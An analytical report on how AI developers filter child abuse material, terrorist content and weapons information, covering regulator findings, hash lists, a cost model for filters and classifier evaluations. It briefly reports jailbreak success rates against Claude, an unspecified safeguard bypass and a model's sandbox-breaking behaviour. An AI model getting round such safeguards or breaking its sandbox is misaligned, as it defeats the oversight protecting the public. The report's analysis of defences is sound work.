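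In its summary of key findings, eSafety reported that Google used hash matching to find known child abuse material in uploaded images and ran classifiers on text prompts for child abuse material, but did neither for terrorist content. Google's detailed answers support the finding about hash matching. The finding about text prompts is too simple, because Google also described general classifiers that block a prompt, or steer Gemini towards a safer answer, when the prompt "may result in violent content". That description probably covers a request for a video script celebrating a massacre, but it might not cover a request for a recruitment speech that never mentions violence.

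Google used hash matching to check images that users uploaded for child abuse material. Press coverage in March 2025 wrongly gave the impression that Google used it to remove such images made with Gemini. A newly generated image would not match anything on a list of known images, so Gemini's outputs depended on classifiers for both kinds of content. The gap between the two kinds was narrower for outputs, because Google ran the same response classifiers for both and added one for sexually explicit responses, which also covered child abuse material.

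Google says it tries to remove certain types of content, such as child sexual abuse material (CSAM), from its training data. It does not try to remove everything objectionable, because a model that has never seen harmful content is worse at recognising it and responding well. This is a reasonable argument for keeping propaganda, which a model may need to identify, explain or rebut. The argument would be hard to make for CSAM, which Google generally can't lawfully keep for training.

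Google also tested Gemini for both kinds of content. Its testers found child-safety violations in the outputs, none of them CSAM that Google had to report, and Google added terms to its blocklists in response. The testers found no weaknesses related to terrorist content, and Google concluded that it didn't need to change anything. That result could mean that the model was robust or that the test was weak. Google described test sets of thousands of adversarial prompts that "may include" some designed to elicit terrorist content, but it did not say how many were.

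### The 86 and 258 user reports

Between April 2023 and February 2024, Google received 86 user reports of suspected AI-generated child abuse material from Gemini. eSafety first published a figure of 258 for reports of suspected AI-generated terrorist content, but issued an addendum in July 2025 after Google asked for a correction. Google had reviewed those 258 reports under Gemini's "Dangerous Content" policies, which cover much more than terrorist content, and nobody has published how many of them concerned terrorism.

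Google also could not tell eSafety how many reports in either group it had confirmed, so the 86 and the 258 are counts of complaints, some of which may have been mistaken. Gemini's feedback button offered users three labels: "Offensive/unsafe", "Not factually correct" and "Other". None was specific to terrorism or child abuse, so the totals depended on how Google's staff sorted the complaints.

A low count would not have been reassuring either, because someone who has deliberately obtained abuse material or propaganda from a chatbot has little reason to report it. The people most likely to complain are those who received something they didn't want or were testing the system. The figures do show that Google could not use its records to answer a basic question about how its safeguards performed.

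### Google's reasons for not scanning stored files

In answering eSafety's questions about Drive, Google gave its fullest reasons for treating terrorist content differently. It used hash matching to look for known terrorist images, videos and documents in files users shared, but not in files they only stored.

Google's main reason was privacy. Only the account owner can open a stored file, and Google argued that users have a "reasonable expectation of privacy" in such files. Sharing a file creates a risk to other people that storing it does not.

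Google also argued that a match reveals little about why someone has a file. Hash matching can find a particular image, but journalists and researchers keep the same images as extremists do. Even a human reviewer may be unable to tell why a file is in someone's private storage. In Google's view, terrorist content also has no agreed definition, unlike child sexual abuse material, so mistakes could damage users' privacy, free expression and access to lawful information.

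To show how much judgement this takes, Google said that 96% of the items its tools flagged on Drive required human review. According to a note elsewhere in Google's answers, the figure refers to flagged items that staff reviewed and confirmed as violations. It therefore measures how often a person was involved in a correct decision, not how often the tools were wrong. Google did not say how many flagged items reviewers cleared, so nobody can calculate the tools' precision from this figure.

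Meta relied on human reviewers far less for Facebook and Instagram, sending them 4.6% and 3.4% of automatically detected terrorist content, respectively. Reddit sent 66.5% and WhatsApp 100%. The companies counted in different ways, so small differences mean little. But the gap between 4.6% and 96% is too large to come only from the nature of terrorist content. It must partly reflect how confident each company wants to be before it acts and what kinds of files its users have.

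Appeals provide a little evidence about wrongful removal. Drive users worldwide appealed against 18 removals for terrorist content, and Google reversed one. On YouTube, Australian users appealed against 251 removals that began with an automated flag, and Google reversed 17, or about 7%. There is no sign of widespread error in these numbers, but many people never appeal, and Google judged the appeals itself.

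Google's weakest reason is the lack of a definition. It had already written one for Drive and YouTube, covering content made by or in support of violent organisations, and enforced it on shared files. Sharing a file does not make it easier to define, so privacy is a much better explanation for the distinction between stored and shared files.

### eSafety's response

eSafety agrees that no universally accepted definition exists. It dealt with this by giving the companies a working description, which noted that the law protects some material used for news and research, and asking each to answer under its own closest equivalent. It also accepted that a tool may be proportionate on one service and not on another, and it reached no conclusion about whether any company's choices were appropriate.

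eSafety's specific criticisms were about how well Google's existing measures worked. One was that Google matched only exact copies. In the July 2025 addendum, eSafety limited this criticism to YouTube, after Google said it had also used a tool that finds partial matches on shared Drive videos. Google also said that YouTube had used classifiers alongside hash matching to find altered versions. eSafety noted that it had not asked about technologies other than hash matching, which shows how much a compelled answer depends on the wording of the question.

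eSafety also objected to Drive's rule for banning accounts. Google closed an account if a known terrorist or violent organisation owned or ran it. A person who acts alone, like the Christchurch attacker, could fall outside that rule.

### Whether the reasons apply to generated content

Google offered these reasons for stored files, and they apply only partly to what a model generates.

Whoever trains an output classifier still has to define what it should catch, such as whether a speech by a fictional militant counts as terrorist content. Judging context is somewhat easier for a chatbot's provider, which can see the request and the earlier conversation, than for a storage service, which may see only a file. But the provider can't confirm that a user who claims to be a novelist is one.

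Human review also works differently, because a moderator can examine a stored file days after a tool flags it, while a chatbot's user expects an answer within seconds. The provider has to let the classifier decide or check some answers later. Google did both on Gemini. It blocked responses that failed its classifiers, and it sampled delivered responses, from which an algorithm picked suspect ones for staff to review.

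Privacy is a weaker objection to automated checks on a chatbot than to scans of stored files, because the chatbot service has to process each prompt to answer it. It is still a serious objection to staff reading conversations. A mistaken block also usually does less harm on a chatbot, since the user can rephrase the request. If Google wrongly restricts a file, the user may be unable to share research or evidence with colleagues.

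Google's practice fits this view, because the company scanned Gemini's outputs for terrorist content but declined to scan private files. In its published answers, Google doesn't explain why it left out hash matching for terrorist images uploaded to Gemini, but some of its reasons for not scanning private files in Drive would also apply. A journalist might upload a still from an attack video to ask where the attack took place, and a hash match could not distinguish that journalist from a supporter.

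### Smaller companies and later disclosures

In October 2025 eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, questioned the makers of four AI companion apps, which offer simulated friends or partners. The apps were Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi. eSafety published the answers in March 2026, according to its *Log 207 Document Set* (2026). The questions covered child abuse material, self-harm and pornography, but not terrorist content.

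eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* describes large differences in protection from July to September 2025. Character.AI used classifiers to look for new child abuse material in prompts and outputs on all the relevant models. Another of the four companies checked prompts on 56% of its models, using only a list of forbidden words and phrases, and did not check outputs at all. It relied on choosing models that it believed were less likely to produce adult content. A third checked prompts on 67% of its models and outputs on half. Two of the companies had no staff dedicated to safety.

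Dedicated filters for child abuse material are common among the largest developers but not universal, even though the law on such material is strict. Legal risk gives a company a reason to build one, but a company with seven employees may lack the money or expertise to cover every model it uses.

Regulators also ask companies about child abuse material more often than about terrorist content. eSafety ordered companies to report on terrorist content only once, but in July 2024 it ordered eight companies to report on child abuse material every six months for two years, according to its *Periodic notice Report 3*. The public therefore has a longer record of failures and improvements for child abuse material, which makes it harder to tell whether companies do less about terrorist content or have only had to disclose less.

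In later work, eSafety has asked four online game companies about both child sexual exploitation and radicalisation. The model-hosting site Hugging Face also changed its terms of use after eSafety intervened, according to eSafety's *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026). The terms, which are not themselves a filter, now require users who upload powerful models to take steps to prevent both child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material.

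### What developers document for their customers

Developers also describe their filters to the businesses that build on their models, because those businesses need to know which settings they can change. The documentation for six products stood as follows in 2025:

| Product | Customers can adjust | Customers cannot simply switch off | Separate filter for terrorist content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini API | Harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit and dangerous content | Child-safety protections | None |
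| OpenAI, moderation model | The score at which they act, in every category | CSAM scanning of uploads to OpenAI's own services | None |
| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI | Hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm | The same filters, unless Microsoft approves | None; terrorism is part of violence |
| Amazon, Bedrock | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct | CSAM detection in uploaded images | None; customers can define a banned topic |
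| Meta, Llama Guard 4 | Every category, and whether to run the filter | Nothing, once downloaded | None; terrorism is part of violent crimes |
| Black Forest Labs, FLUX image API | Gore and some other categories | Filters for CSAM and non-consensual intimate images | None |

Customers usually can't adjust filters for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but terrorist content usually falls under a broader category that they can adjust. Llama Guard is an exception because it is an open-weight filter that customers run themselves. The usual arrangement suits customers with lawful reasons to handle violent material, such as news archives, war game developers and companies that moderate extremist posts, none of which have a comparable reason to generate CSAM.

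A customer can't always loosen one part of a broad category without loosening the rest. A game studio that relaxes a violence filter to allow battle scenes may also let through violent propaganda. In 2025 Google left the adjustable filters off by default on its newer Gemini models, so a customer who changed nothing relied mainly on the model's own training to refuse requests for such content.

A system without a separate category for terrorist content may still detect it. A violence classifier may catch most execution videos, for example. But the developer is unlikely to publish a recall figure for terrorist content, because it doesn't measure that content separately. Products also categorize content differently. Meta's filter has its own category for child sexual exploitation, while Microsoft's documentation places child exploitation within sexual content. Some developers separately filter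 information about mass-casualty weapons, which poses a different danger than propaganda does.

### The Safety by Design commitments

In April 2024 a group of AI companies made public commitments on child safety, known as Safety by Design. The US nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human organised the commitments. The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI, along with the model-sharing site Civitai and the visual-effects company Metaphysic.

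Companies promised that during development they would keep abuse material out of training data and test their models for misuse. At release, they would check prompts and outputs and assess models before hosting them. After release, they would remove services that help people make abuse material and keep their protections up to date. They also promised to publish their progress.

The commitments are voluntary and set no minimum recall or maximum false positive rate. A company can truthfully say that it checks outputs, whether its classifier catches 50% or 95% of abuse material.

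Thorn's early progress reports covered Civitai and Metaphysic, two of the smallest signatories, and found that they had only partly kept their promises. Civitai screened prompts and outputs, but Thorn asked it to compare content with verified CSAM hash lists and to assess the models it already hosted. Metaphysic had checked its training data but still needed to test systematically whether its models could produce CSAM. The lack of systematic testing is unsurprising because the most direct test, trying to generate CSAM, could be a crime.

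These reports are more useful than a company's own announcement because Thorn, an outside specialist, checked the company's actions against a fixed list and named what was missing. But Thorn relied largely on information from the companies. It also supplies detection tools to the industry, including to OpenAI, so it has a commercial interest in companies adopting more of them. This doesn't make its findings wrong, but an auditor with direct access to the systems and nothing to sell would provide stronger evidence.

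For terrorist content, the nearest equivalent is the Christchurch Call, an agreement between governments and technology companies that followed the 2019 attack in Christchurch. It concentrated on platforms where people post and livestream, and did not give developers of generative models a comparable list of steps for training data, outputs and model hosting.

### Shared hash lists

Companies also share the results of earlier detections. For CSAM, the main hash lists come from NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), whose analysts check each file before adding its hash, so a company that finds a match can be fairly sure the file is illegal.

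The main list for terrorist content belongs to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. Its members submit hashes of images, videos, PDFs and web addresses. The companies themselves decide what to submit, using shared criteria, and a listing does not mean the content has been found illegal.

Google imports all of GIFCT's hashes, then reviews whether matching content breaks its own policies. A match with a CSAM list needs much less review because the purpose of the copy hardly matters.

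Deciding what to list is also harder for terrorist content than for CSAM, because a CSAM image qualifies by what it depicts, whoever made it. GIFCT first tied its database to people and groups on the United Nations sanctions list, most of whom had links to al-Qaida or Islamic State. This gave companies a neutral rule but left out many far-right attackers. After Christchurch, GIFCT added a process for attacks by people with no connection to a listed group.

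Telegram told eSafety that it matched files against material it had already removed from its own service, and took no hashes from the shared lists run by GIFCT, NCMEC or the IWF. It later said that it reviewed databases from Europol, the EU's police agency, and was joining IWF programmes. WhatsApp used its own hashes and Meta's.

Google did not use hash matching to check Gemini for known terrorist content, although it already had the hashes to do so. Its internal database of such content, which includes hashes accepted from GIFCT, was available to every Google service that used hash matching for terrorist content. Connecting Gemini to the database would still have taken engineering work and probably more reviewers, and it would have helped only with uploaded files.

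### What self-reporting cannot show

A list of tools does not show how many harmful items get past them. The figures companies publish can also sound better than they are. Meta told eSafety that it had found 100% of the terrorist content on Messenger before any user reported it. In the same answers, it said it had no tools to look for new terrorist content in private messages and depended on user reports where messages were encrypted.

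Both statements can be true, because the percentage covers only content from Australian users that Meta found and removed. If Meta removes ten items and its tools found all ten, the result is 100%, even if it missed another thousand. Calculating recall would require an estimate of the missed content.

YouTube estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules by having reviewers check the videos from a sample of all views. The sample includes videos that no tool flagged, so it can reveal violations the tools missed. The estimate covers all of YouTube's rules together rather than terrorist content alone, and Google gave eSafety no similar figure for Gemini.

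The companion-app companies reported even less. When eSafety asked for the error rate of each tool, one company had no figures for any of them. Another had stopped recording some rates and did not know the rest. A third described its error rates only as high, medium or low. Character.AI said it measured precision and recall, but its methods did not produce a single error rate. eSafety did not test any of the tools or comment on how well they worked.

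Even a regulator that can compel a company to answer can't obtain a measurement the company never made. In a statement marking 10 years in the role, eSafety's commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, called for regulators to have the technical skills and powers to examine platforms and AI systems for themselves. She argued that company policies and assurances are not enough to establish whether safeguards work, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*.

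## When a separate filter is worth its cost

Google's main reasons for treating terrorist content differently were privacy and context, and both are largely claims about what a filter's mistakes would cost. A simple inequality shows which quantities such claims depend on. A filter is worth adding when

*N*[*prH* − (1 − *p*)*fC*] > *K*

Here *N* is the number of requests in some period, *p* the share that are harmful, *r* the filter's recall and *f* its false positive rate. *H* is the harm averted by each correct block, *C* the cost of each wrongful block, and *K* the cost of running the filter over that period.

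At the hypothetical service described earlier, the filter catches 95 of the 100 harmful requests made each day and wrongly blocks about 10,000 of the nearly 10 million harmless ones. If running the filter costs nothing, it is worth having only if 95*H* is greater than 10,000*C*, which means that *H* must exceed about 105 times *C*. Small changes to the example move that figure a long way:

| Version of the example | Extra harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | *H* must exceed |
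|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | about 10,000 | 105*C* |
| Harmful requests are ten times as common | 950 | about 10,000 | 11*C* |
| The false positive rate is halved | 95 | about 5,000 | 53*C* |
| The model already refuses 80 of the 100 | 19 | about 10,000 | 526*C* |

Nobody can measure *H* and *C* exactly, and people will disagree about how to weigh harm to a child against wrongly blocking a biology student, but rough values are often enough. The filter passes in every row of the table if each catch prevents harm thousands of times worse than a wrongful block, and it fails in every row if that harm is only five times worse.

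### What the model already refuses

The last row matters because a model's own training already leads it to refuse many harmful requests. Recall in the formula must therefore count only the harmful requests that the model would otherwise have answered. If a filter catches 95 of 100 harmful requests but the model would have refused 94 of those 95 anyway, the filter stops only one more.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers filter information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports tests using prompts designed to get around the safeguards of Claude, Anthropic's model. When Claude's own training was the only safeguard, 86% of the prompts succeeded, compared with 4.4% when the classifiers were running. The classifiers therefore stopped about 95% of the attacks that Claude would have let through. Because these were deliberate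 attacks, the 86% does not measure how often Claude answers harmful requests from ordinary users.

The kind of harm for which a filter would help most can differ between models, so a developer has to test the model it plans to release. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes results for two open-weight text models, tested on difficult conversations without a separate filter. The larger model avoided unsafe replies in 96.7% of the tests on sexual content involving minors and 93.2% of those on extremism, so an extremism filter would have had about twice as much left to catch. The smaller model scored 86.6% and 95.1%, so a filter for sexual content involving minors would have had nearly three times as much left to catch as one for extremism.

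### The fall in running costs

*K* has two parts. The first is the cost of writing a policy, collecting examples and training a classifier, which is roughly the same whether a service has a thousand users or a hundred million. The second is the cost of computing power, which grows with the number of requests. A large company can spread the first part over far more traffic, which helps explain why some small companion-app companies had almost no filters.

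The computing cost of a separate filter has fallen sharply. Anthropic's first classifier system, from 2025, added 23.7% to the cost of computing Claude's answers. Its second, from January 2026, adds about 1%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the compute its filter needs. Anthropic first replaced separate checks on prompts and answers with one classifier that reads each answer together with its prompt. This was harder to fool but used 50% more compute than the old system. Anthropic then put a smaller classifier in front of it, so that the larger one examined only about 10% of traffic. With other improvements, this reduced compute to 27.8% of the old system's.

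In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple calculation on the numbers the model already produces while it writes an answer. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), against about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sends 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system costs 3.5% as much as the old one. A probe needs access to the model's internal calculations, so a company that rents a model through another company's service can't add one itself.

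The newer, cheaper system also blocks fewer harmless requests, but the size of the drop depends on which measurement of the older design is used. Anthropic reports a fall from 0.38% to 0.05%. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the older design, it refused 0.073% of real traffic, so most of that fall did not come from the new design. At the hypothetical service, with recall still at 95%, *H* would have to exceed 400 times *C* at a rate of 0.38%, 77 times *C* at 0.073% and 53 times *C* at 0.05%.

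These figures are for text about weapons. An image service would need its own measurements, but running a check that uses little compute on everything, and a more careful check only on suspicious items, could work there too.

### Three categories compared

With running costs this low for a large developer, the choice depends mostly on the terms inside the brackets. They differ considerably between CSAM, terrorist content and information that helps someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon:

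| | CSAM | Terrorist content | Weapons information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of definition (*f*) | High; depends mainly on what an image shows | Low; no agreed definition | Clear at the extremes, unclear in much ordinary science |
| Reference data (*r* and *K*) | Hash lists, but few companies may train on the images | Hash lists, and examples that companies can usually keep | No hash list, but developers can write examples |
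| Dependence on context (*f*) | Low | High | High |
| Severity (*H*) | Severe for each victim | From slight to severe | Potentially catastrophic |
| Legitimate users blocked (*f* and *C*) | Few | Journalists, historians, moderators, novelists | Biologists, chemists, doctors, students |

A CSAM filter passes the test most easily. The harm is severe, and almost nobody has a lawful reason to ask for the material, so the harmless requests it might block are mainly those that resemble CSAM, such as a parent's request to edit a beach photograph. How much a mistake harms the user also depends on what the company does next. A parent whose edit is blocked can try another picture, but may face a police inquiry if the company reports them to the authorities. The company can therefore block at a low score and require a person to confirm the image before reporting anyone, which amounts to using a different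 *C* for each action.

Terrorist content is harder to assess because *H* varies so much within the category. One more propaganda poster may add little to what is already online, while usable instructions for an attack could lead to deaths. Wrongful blocks also affect people who need the material for their work. A filter for the whole category could fail the test even if one for attack instructions would pass easily. Developers that filter weapons information separately already cover some of the most dangerous material.

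### Why weapons information has a filter

A separate filter for weapons information can be worthwhile even without reference data. No hash list exists for this information, and one would be of little use because a user can ask for the same instructions in many different ways. Anthropic instead wrote a "constitution", a set of rules on what Claude may and may not help with, and used it to generate artificial training examples. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents.

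Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, although it expected many false positives. It accepted them because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic", according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company's tests had found that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they could not find anywhere else.

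Under the formula, a rare disaster can outweigh thousands of wrongly blocked requests. Suppose each caught request had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to an attack that killed 10,000 people. Each catch would then save 0.01 lives on average. At 105 wrongful blocks per catch, the filter would save one life for about every 10,500 harmless requests it blocked.

The weakness of this argument is that the one-in-a-million figure is a guess, and a large enough imagined disaster could justify blocking almost anything. Wrongful blocks can also harm people. Anthropic itself points out that scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by studying toxic components of snake venom. If a filter delays such research, *C* includes the harm to patients who wait longer for treatment.

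*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the blocking became a running joke among users and that some of their sessions stopped in the middle of a task. In August Anthropic rewrote the rules, consulted experts and retrained the classifier, which reduced blocked biology requests by about 85%. The classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, along with some material that is very likely harmless but close to what the rules prohibit.

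Anthropic also made each block less disruptive to users. Fable passes a blocked biology request to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, so most users still get an answer. This reduces *C* to the difference in quality between Fable's answer and Opus 5's. It also reduces *H* a little, because Opus 5 may still give a malicious user some help.

### One model in two versions

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released a newer model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

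*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable blocks most biology research and high-risk security work, such as writing code that exploits a software flaw. These blocks rarely matter to ordinary users, but they remove much of the model's usefulness for professional biologists.

This arrangement makes sense under the cost rule even though both versions could do the same damage. Vetting should make harmful requests rarer among Mythos users, which lowers *p*. Those users also lose more when a filter blocks their work, which raises *C*. So the same filter can be worth using for the public but not for an approved laboratory. Because vetting can fail, Anthropic also keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse.

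On a published benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Because the scores average over many sciences, they are a poor measure of the loss to a virologist, whose requests Fable may block routinely.

The company also recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, including about 40% fewer in biology. It says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, the classifier has improved, and *f* has fallen without worsening *r*. A fall in blocks alone would not show this, because a company can also reduce blocks by raising the threshold and letting more harmful requests through.

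### Other explanations for developers' choices

A company may say it added a filter because the harm is severe when it has other motives. One is legal exposure, which clearly matters for CSAM because of laws against possessing it and the EU's new ban.

Government pressure also affected Fable. In the summer of 2026, the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's models after someone found a way around the safeguards. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it had a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Fable already had strong safeguards when it was first released on 9 June, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes. Because the controls came later, they can explain only the added classifier.

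Reputation is harder to rule out as a motive. A chatbot that writes recruitment speeches for a terrorist group would embarrass its developer, yet the major products usually leave such content to broad filters that customers can adjust, which is evidence against reputation as the main reason. But a company that markets itself as careful may benefit from strict biology filters even while users joke about them. Anthropic's willingness to frustrate paying customers makes its stated concern about catastrophe more credible, but fear of being blamed for a catastrophe could also explain that willingness.

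AI developers' existing moderation tools make a filter easier to build, but they don't determine which categories get one. They may explain Google's use of hash matching to find known CSAM in images uploaded to Gemini. But Google also had a database of terrorist hashes and did not connect Gemini to it, and Anthropic had to create both the rules and the training examples to filter weapons information.

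Some filters protect the developer rather than the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 also diverted certain requests for distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic described further safeguards against using Claude to develop competing models. It expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and users would not see when they were active.

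Those filters show that a company's own calculation of *H* includes harm to itself, such as fines, lawsuits and lost business. For CSAM and weapons, the company's interests mostly align with the public's. They may diverge for terrorist content, where the public bears most of the harm and few laws hold developers responsible for what their chatbots write. A filter could then be worth its cost for society but not for the company that would have to pay for it.

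### Classifiers that read a written policy

The discussion so far assumes that each category needs its own classifier. But some newer classifiers take a written policy as input each time they check an item, so one model could in principle cover every category.

A traditional classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled as allowed or forbidden, not from the policy itself, so changing the policy requires new labels and more training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models that take a policy and a piece of content and return a decision with their reasoning. An operator can change the rules by editing the policy text. OpenAI recommends this approach for new or fast-changing harms, subjects with many fine distinctions, and risks with too few examples to train a good classifier.

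Terrorist content fits that description well. A policy could forbid praise for an attack but allow news reports about it, and the operator could add a new group on the day it appears. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of flexibility with 265 images and 28 policies, including policies for journalism, medical education and strict family settings. Nearly all the images were allowed under one policy and forbidden under another, so a classifier that ignored the policy could do little better than chance.

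| Type of classifier | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Six existing specialised filters | 47% to 53% |
| Best general-purpose model | 74.2% |
| Song and colleagues' policy reader | 78.1% |
| People | 89.0% |

The policy reader took about 0.16 seconds per image, compared with almost 6 seconds for the best general-purpose model. But the policy reader's accuracy fell from 86.3% on the kinds of policy it had trained on to 69.9% on new kinds, and handling new policies is the main reason to use such a classifier.

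Other results show the same difficulty with unfamiliar rules. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models long policies and asked them to list every rule that a conversation had broken. The best model, GPT-5.5, got the whole list right in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when some rules changed the effect of others, and 12.9% when the policy also used invented concepts. A filter usually has to decide only whether to block, which is easier than naming every broken rule. But a policy on terrorist content would need rules that change the effect of others, such as exceptions for news, research and fiction.

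Training on written policies may not solve the problem either. In a *UniGuard* (2026) experiment, it raised a small classifier's score from 64.78 to 70.26 on a benchmark with similar policies, but improved scores only slightly on two others.

Speed is becoming less of an obstacle for filters that read a written policy. According to *LPG* (2026), fixed-category filters are widely used because they are "fast and decisive", whereas a filter that reads a policy may have to get through a long document first. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a policy-reading filter that finds the relevant policy and applies it in 240 milliseconds on average. The classification step alone takes 58 milliseconds and is right in 93.72% of test cases.

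That accuracy would still be far too low for a filter that checked everything. If the classifier made mistakes at the same rate on harmless requests, the hypothetical service would wrongly block about 628,000 of them a day, and *H* would have to exceed roughly 6,700 times *C*. Everyday requests are probably easier to classify than test cases, so the real figure could be much lower, but it would have to be more than 60 times lower to match the original filter.

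OpenAI makes policy readers but still uses category-specific classifiers. It reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, one of its policy readers, and it suggests training one for more complex risks. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to find content on the subject, then has an internal policy reader examine that content. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of all computing power in some of its recent launches.

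A policy reader can't replace hash matching for known CSAM files. There is a stronger case for using one on terrorist content, because it avoids much of the cost of training a separate classifier and can partly account for context. The operator would still need labelled examples of propaganda, news and fiction to measure how much the filter catches and whom it wrongly blocks.

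## Tests on labelled examples

Before releasing a filter, a developer usually tests it on examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. Staff write a policy, collect examples of both kinds and label each one, ideally with two people working separately. They keep these examples out of the filter's training data, because a filter can do well on examples it was trained on and still fail on new ones.

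They also fix the threshold in advance, using a different set of examples, because if they chose it after seeing the test results, they would tend to pick the value that happened to suit those items. They then run the filter and calculate its recall and false positive rate for each category.

### How the choice of examples changes the result

Test results for software that finds children in pictures depend a lot on which pictures are used. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tried more than 20 methods, and the best found 93.9% of the pictures that contained a child. Caetano and colleagues reported 99.0% for a similar method at about the same time, but they tested only pictures whose captions contained words such as "children" or "family", and they did not count drawings or paintings of children. Creţu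 and colleagues point out that both choices made the task easier.

The harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones. A nudity classifier will have almost no false positives on landscapes and office furniture, but its false positive rate will rise if the testers add beach photographs, medical images and Renaissance paintings.

Overlap with the training data can also inflate a score. One model in the child-detection tests had been trained on 1,983 of the 10,000 test images. Creţu and colleagues repeated the test without those images, and recall changed by no more than two or three percentage points. Edited copies of an image cause the same problem if one version is in the training data and another is in the test. OpenAI's model card for its new CSAM classifier has a section on removing duplicates (OpenAI, 2026).

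A developer can avoid choosing a threshold by reporting a score that covers all of them. For its general moderation model, OpenAI reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the threshold moves from strict to loose. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing gets a score equal to the share of harmful items in the test set. On text, the model scored 0.872 for sexual content involving minors, 0.950 for sexual content in general and 0.711 for threatening hate speech. The model has no category for terrorism or extremism.

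Such scores are hard to compare because precision depends on how common harmful items are in each test, which OpenAI does not report. Threatening hate speech may be harder to recognise, or the test may have contained less of it. The results date from September 2024, although OpenAI published the document in June 2026.

### Results by category for ChatGPT Images 2.5

Developers publish safety reports called system cards with new models, and these often describe tests of the whole service rather than one filter. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes one from September 2026, in which OpenAI wrote difficult prompts intended to produce forbidden images and ran them through the full system. Each prompt had one of three outcomes: the system made a harmless image, a check blocked the request or the image, or a forbidden image got through.

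The table gives results for Sunburst, one of the two models behind the product. The last column shows the older ChatGPT Images 2.0 for comparison.

| Category | Harmless image | Blocked | Forbidden image got through | Same, Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
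| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 2.45% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.64% |

The perfect score for extremism may come from very few prompts. OpenAI does not publish the number, but the figures in that row match a test of 39 prompts that produced 33 harmless images and six blocks, with one failure for the older model. The figures for sexual content match a test of 193 prompts. The real numbers could be multiples of these.

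If there were 39 extremism prompts, the improvement from 2.56% to zero came from a single prompt. A system that let through 7.4% of such prompts would still have a one-in-20 chance of a perfect score. For sexual content, one failure in 193 rules out failure rates above about 2.4% with 95% confidence. The evidence is therefore stronger for sexual content, even though extremism has the better score. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the new models and the old one in how often forbidden images got through.

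On these prompts, the separate checks also made much more difference for sexual content than for extremism. The model produced a harmless image for most of the extremism prompts, which left little for the checks to block. It did so for only about one in ten of the sexual prompts, and the checks blocked nearly all the rest. The prompts may explain part of this gap, since nothing suggests that OpenAI made the two sets equally explicit.

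The card does not give recall for any single filter, but we can estimate it roughly by assuming that every blocked prompt would otherwise have produced a forbidden image. With the smallest counts that fit the card's figures, the checks caught 172 of 173 such prompts for sexual content and all six for extremism. Some blocked prompts would probably have produced harmless images, so the true recall could be a little lower.

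The test also doesn't measure false positives, because OpenAI intended every prompt to break the rules. A system that refused every request would score zero, the best possible result, in the column for forbidden images.

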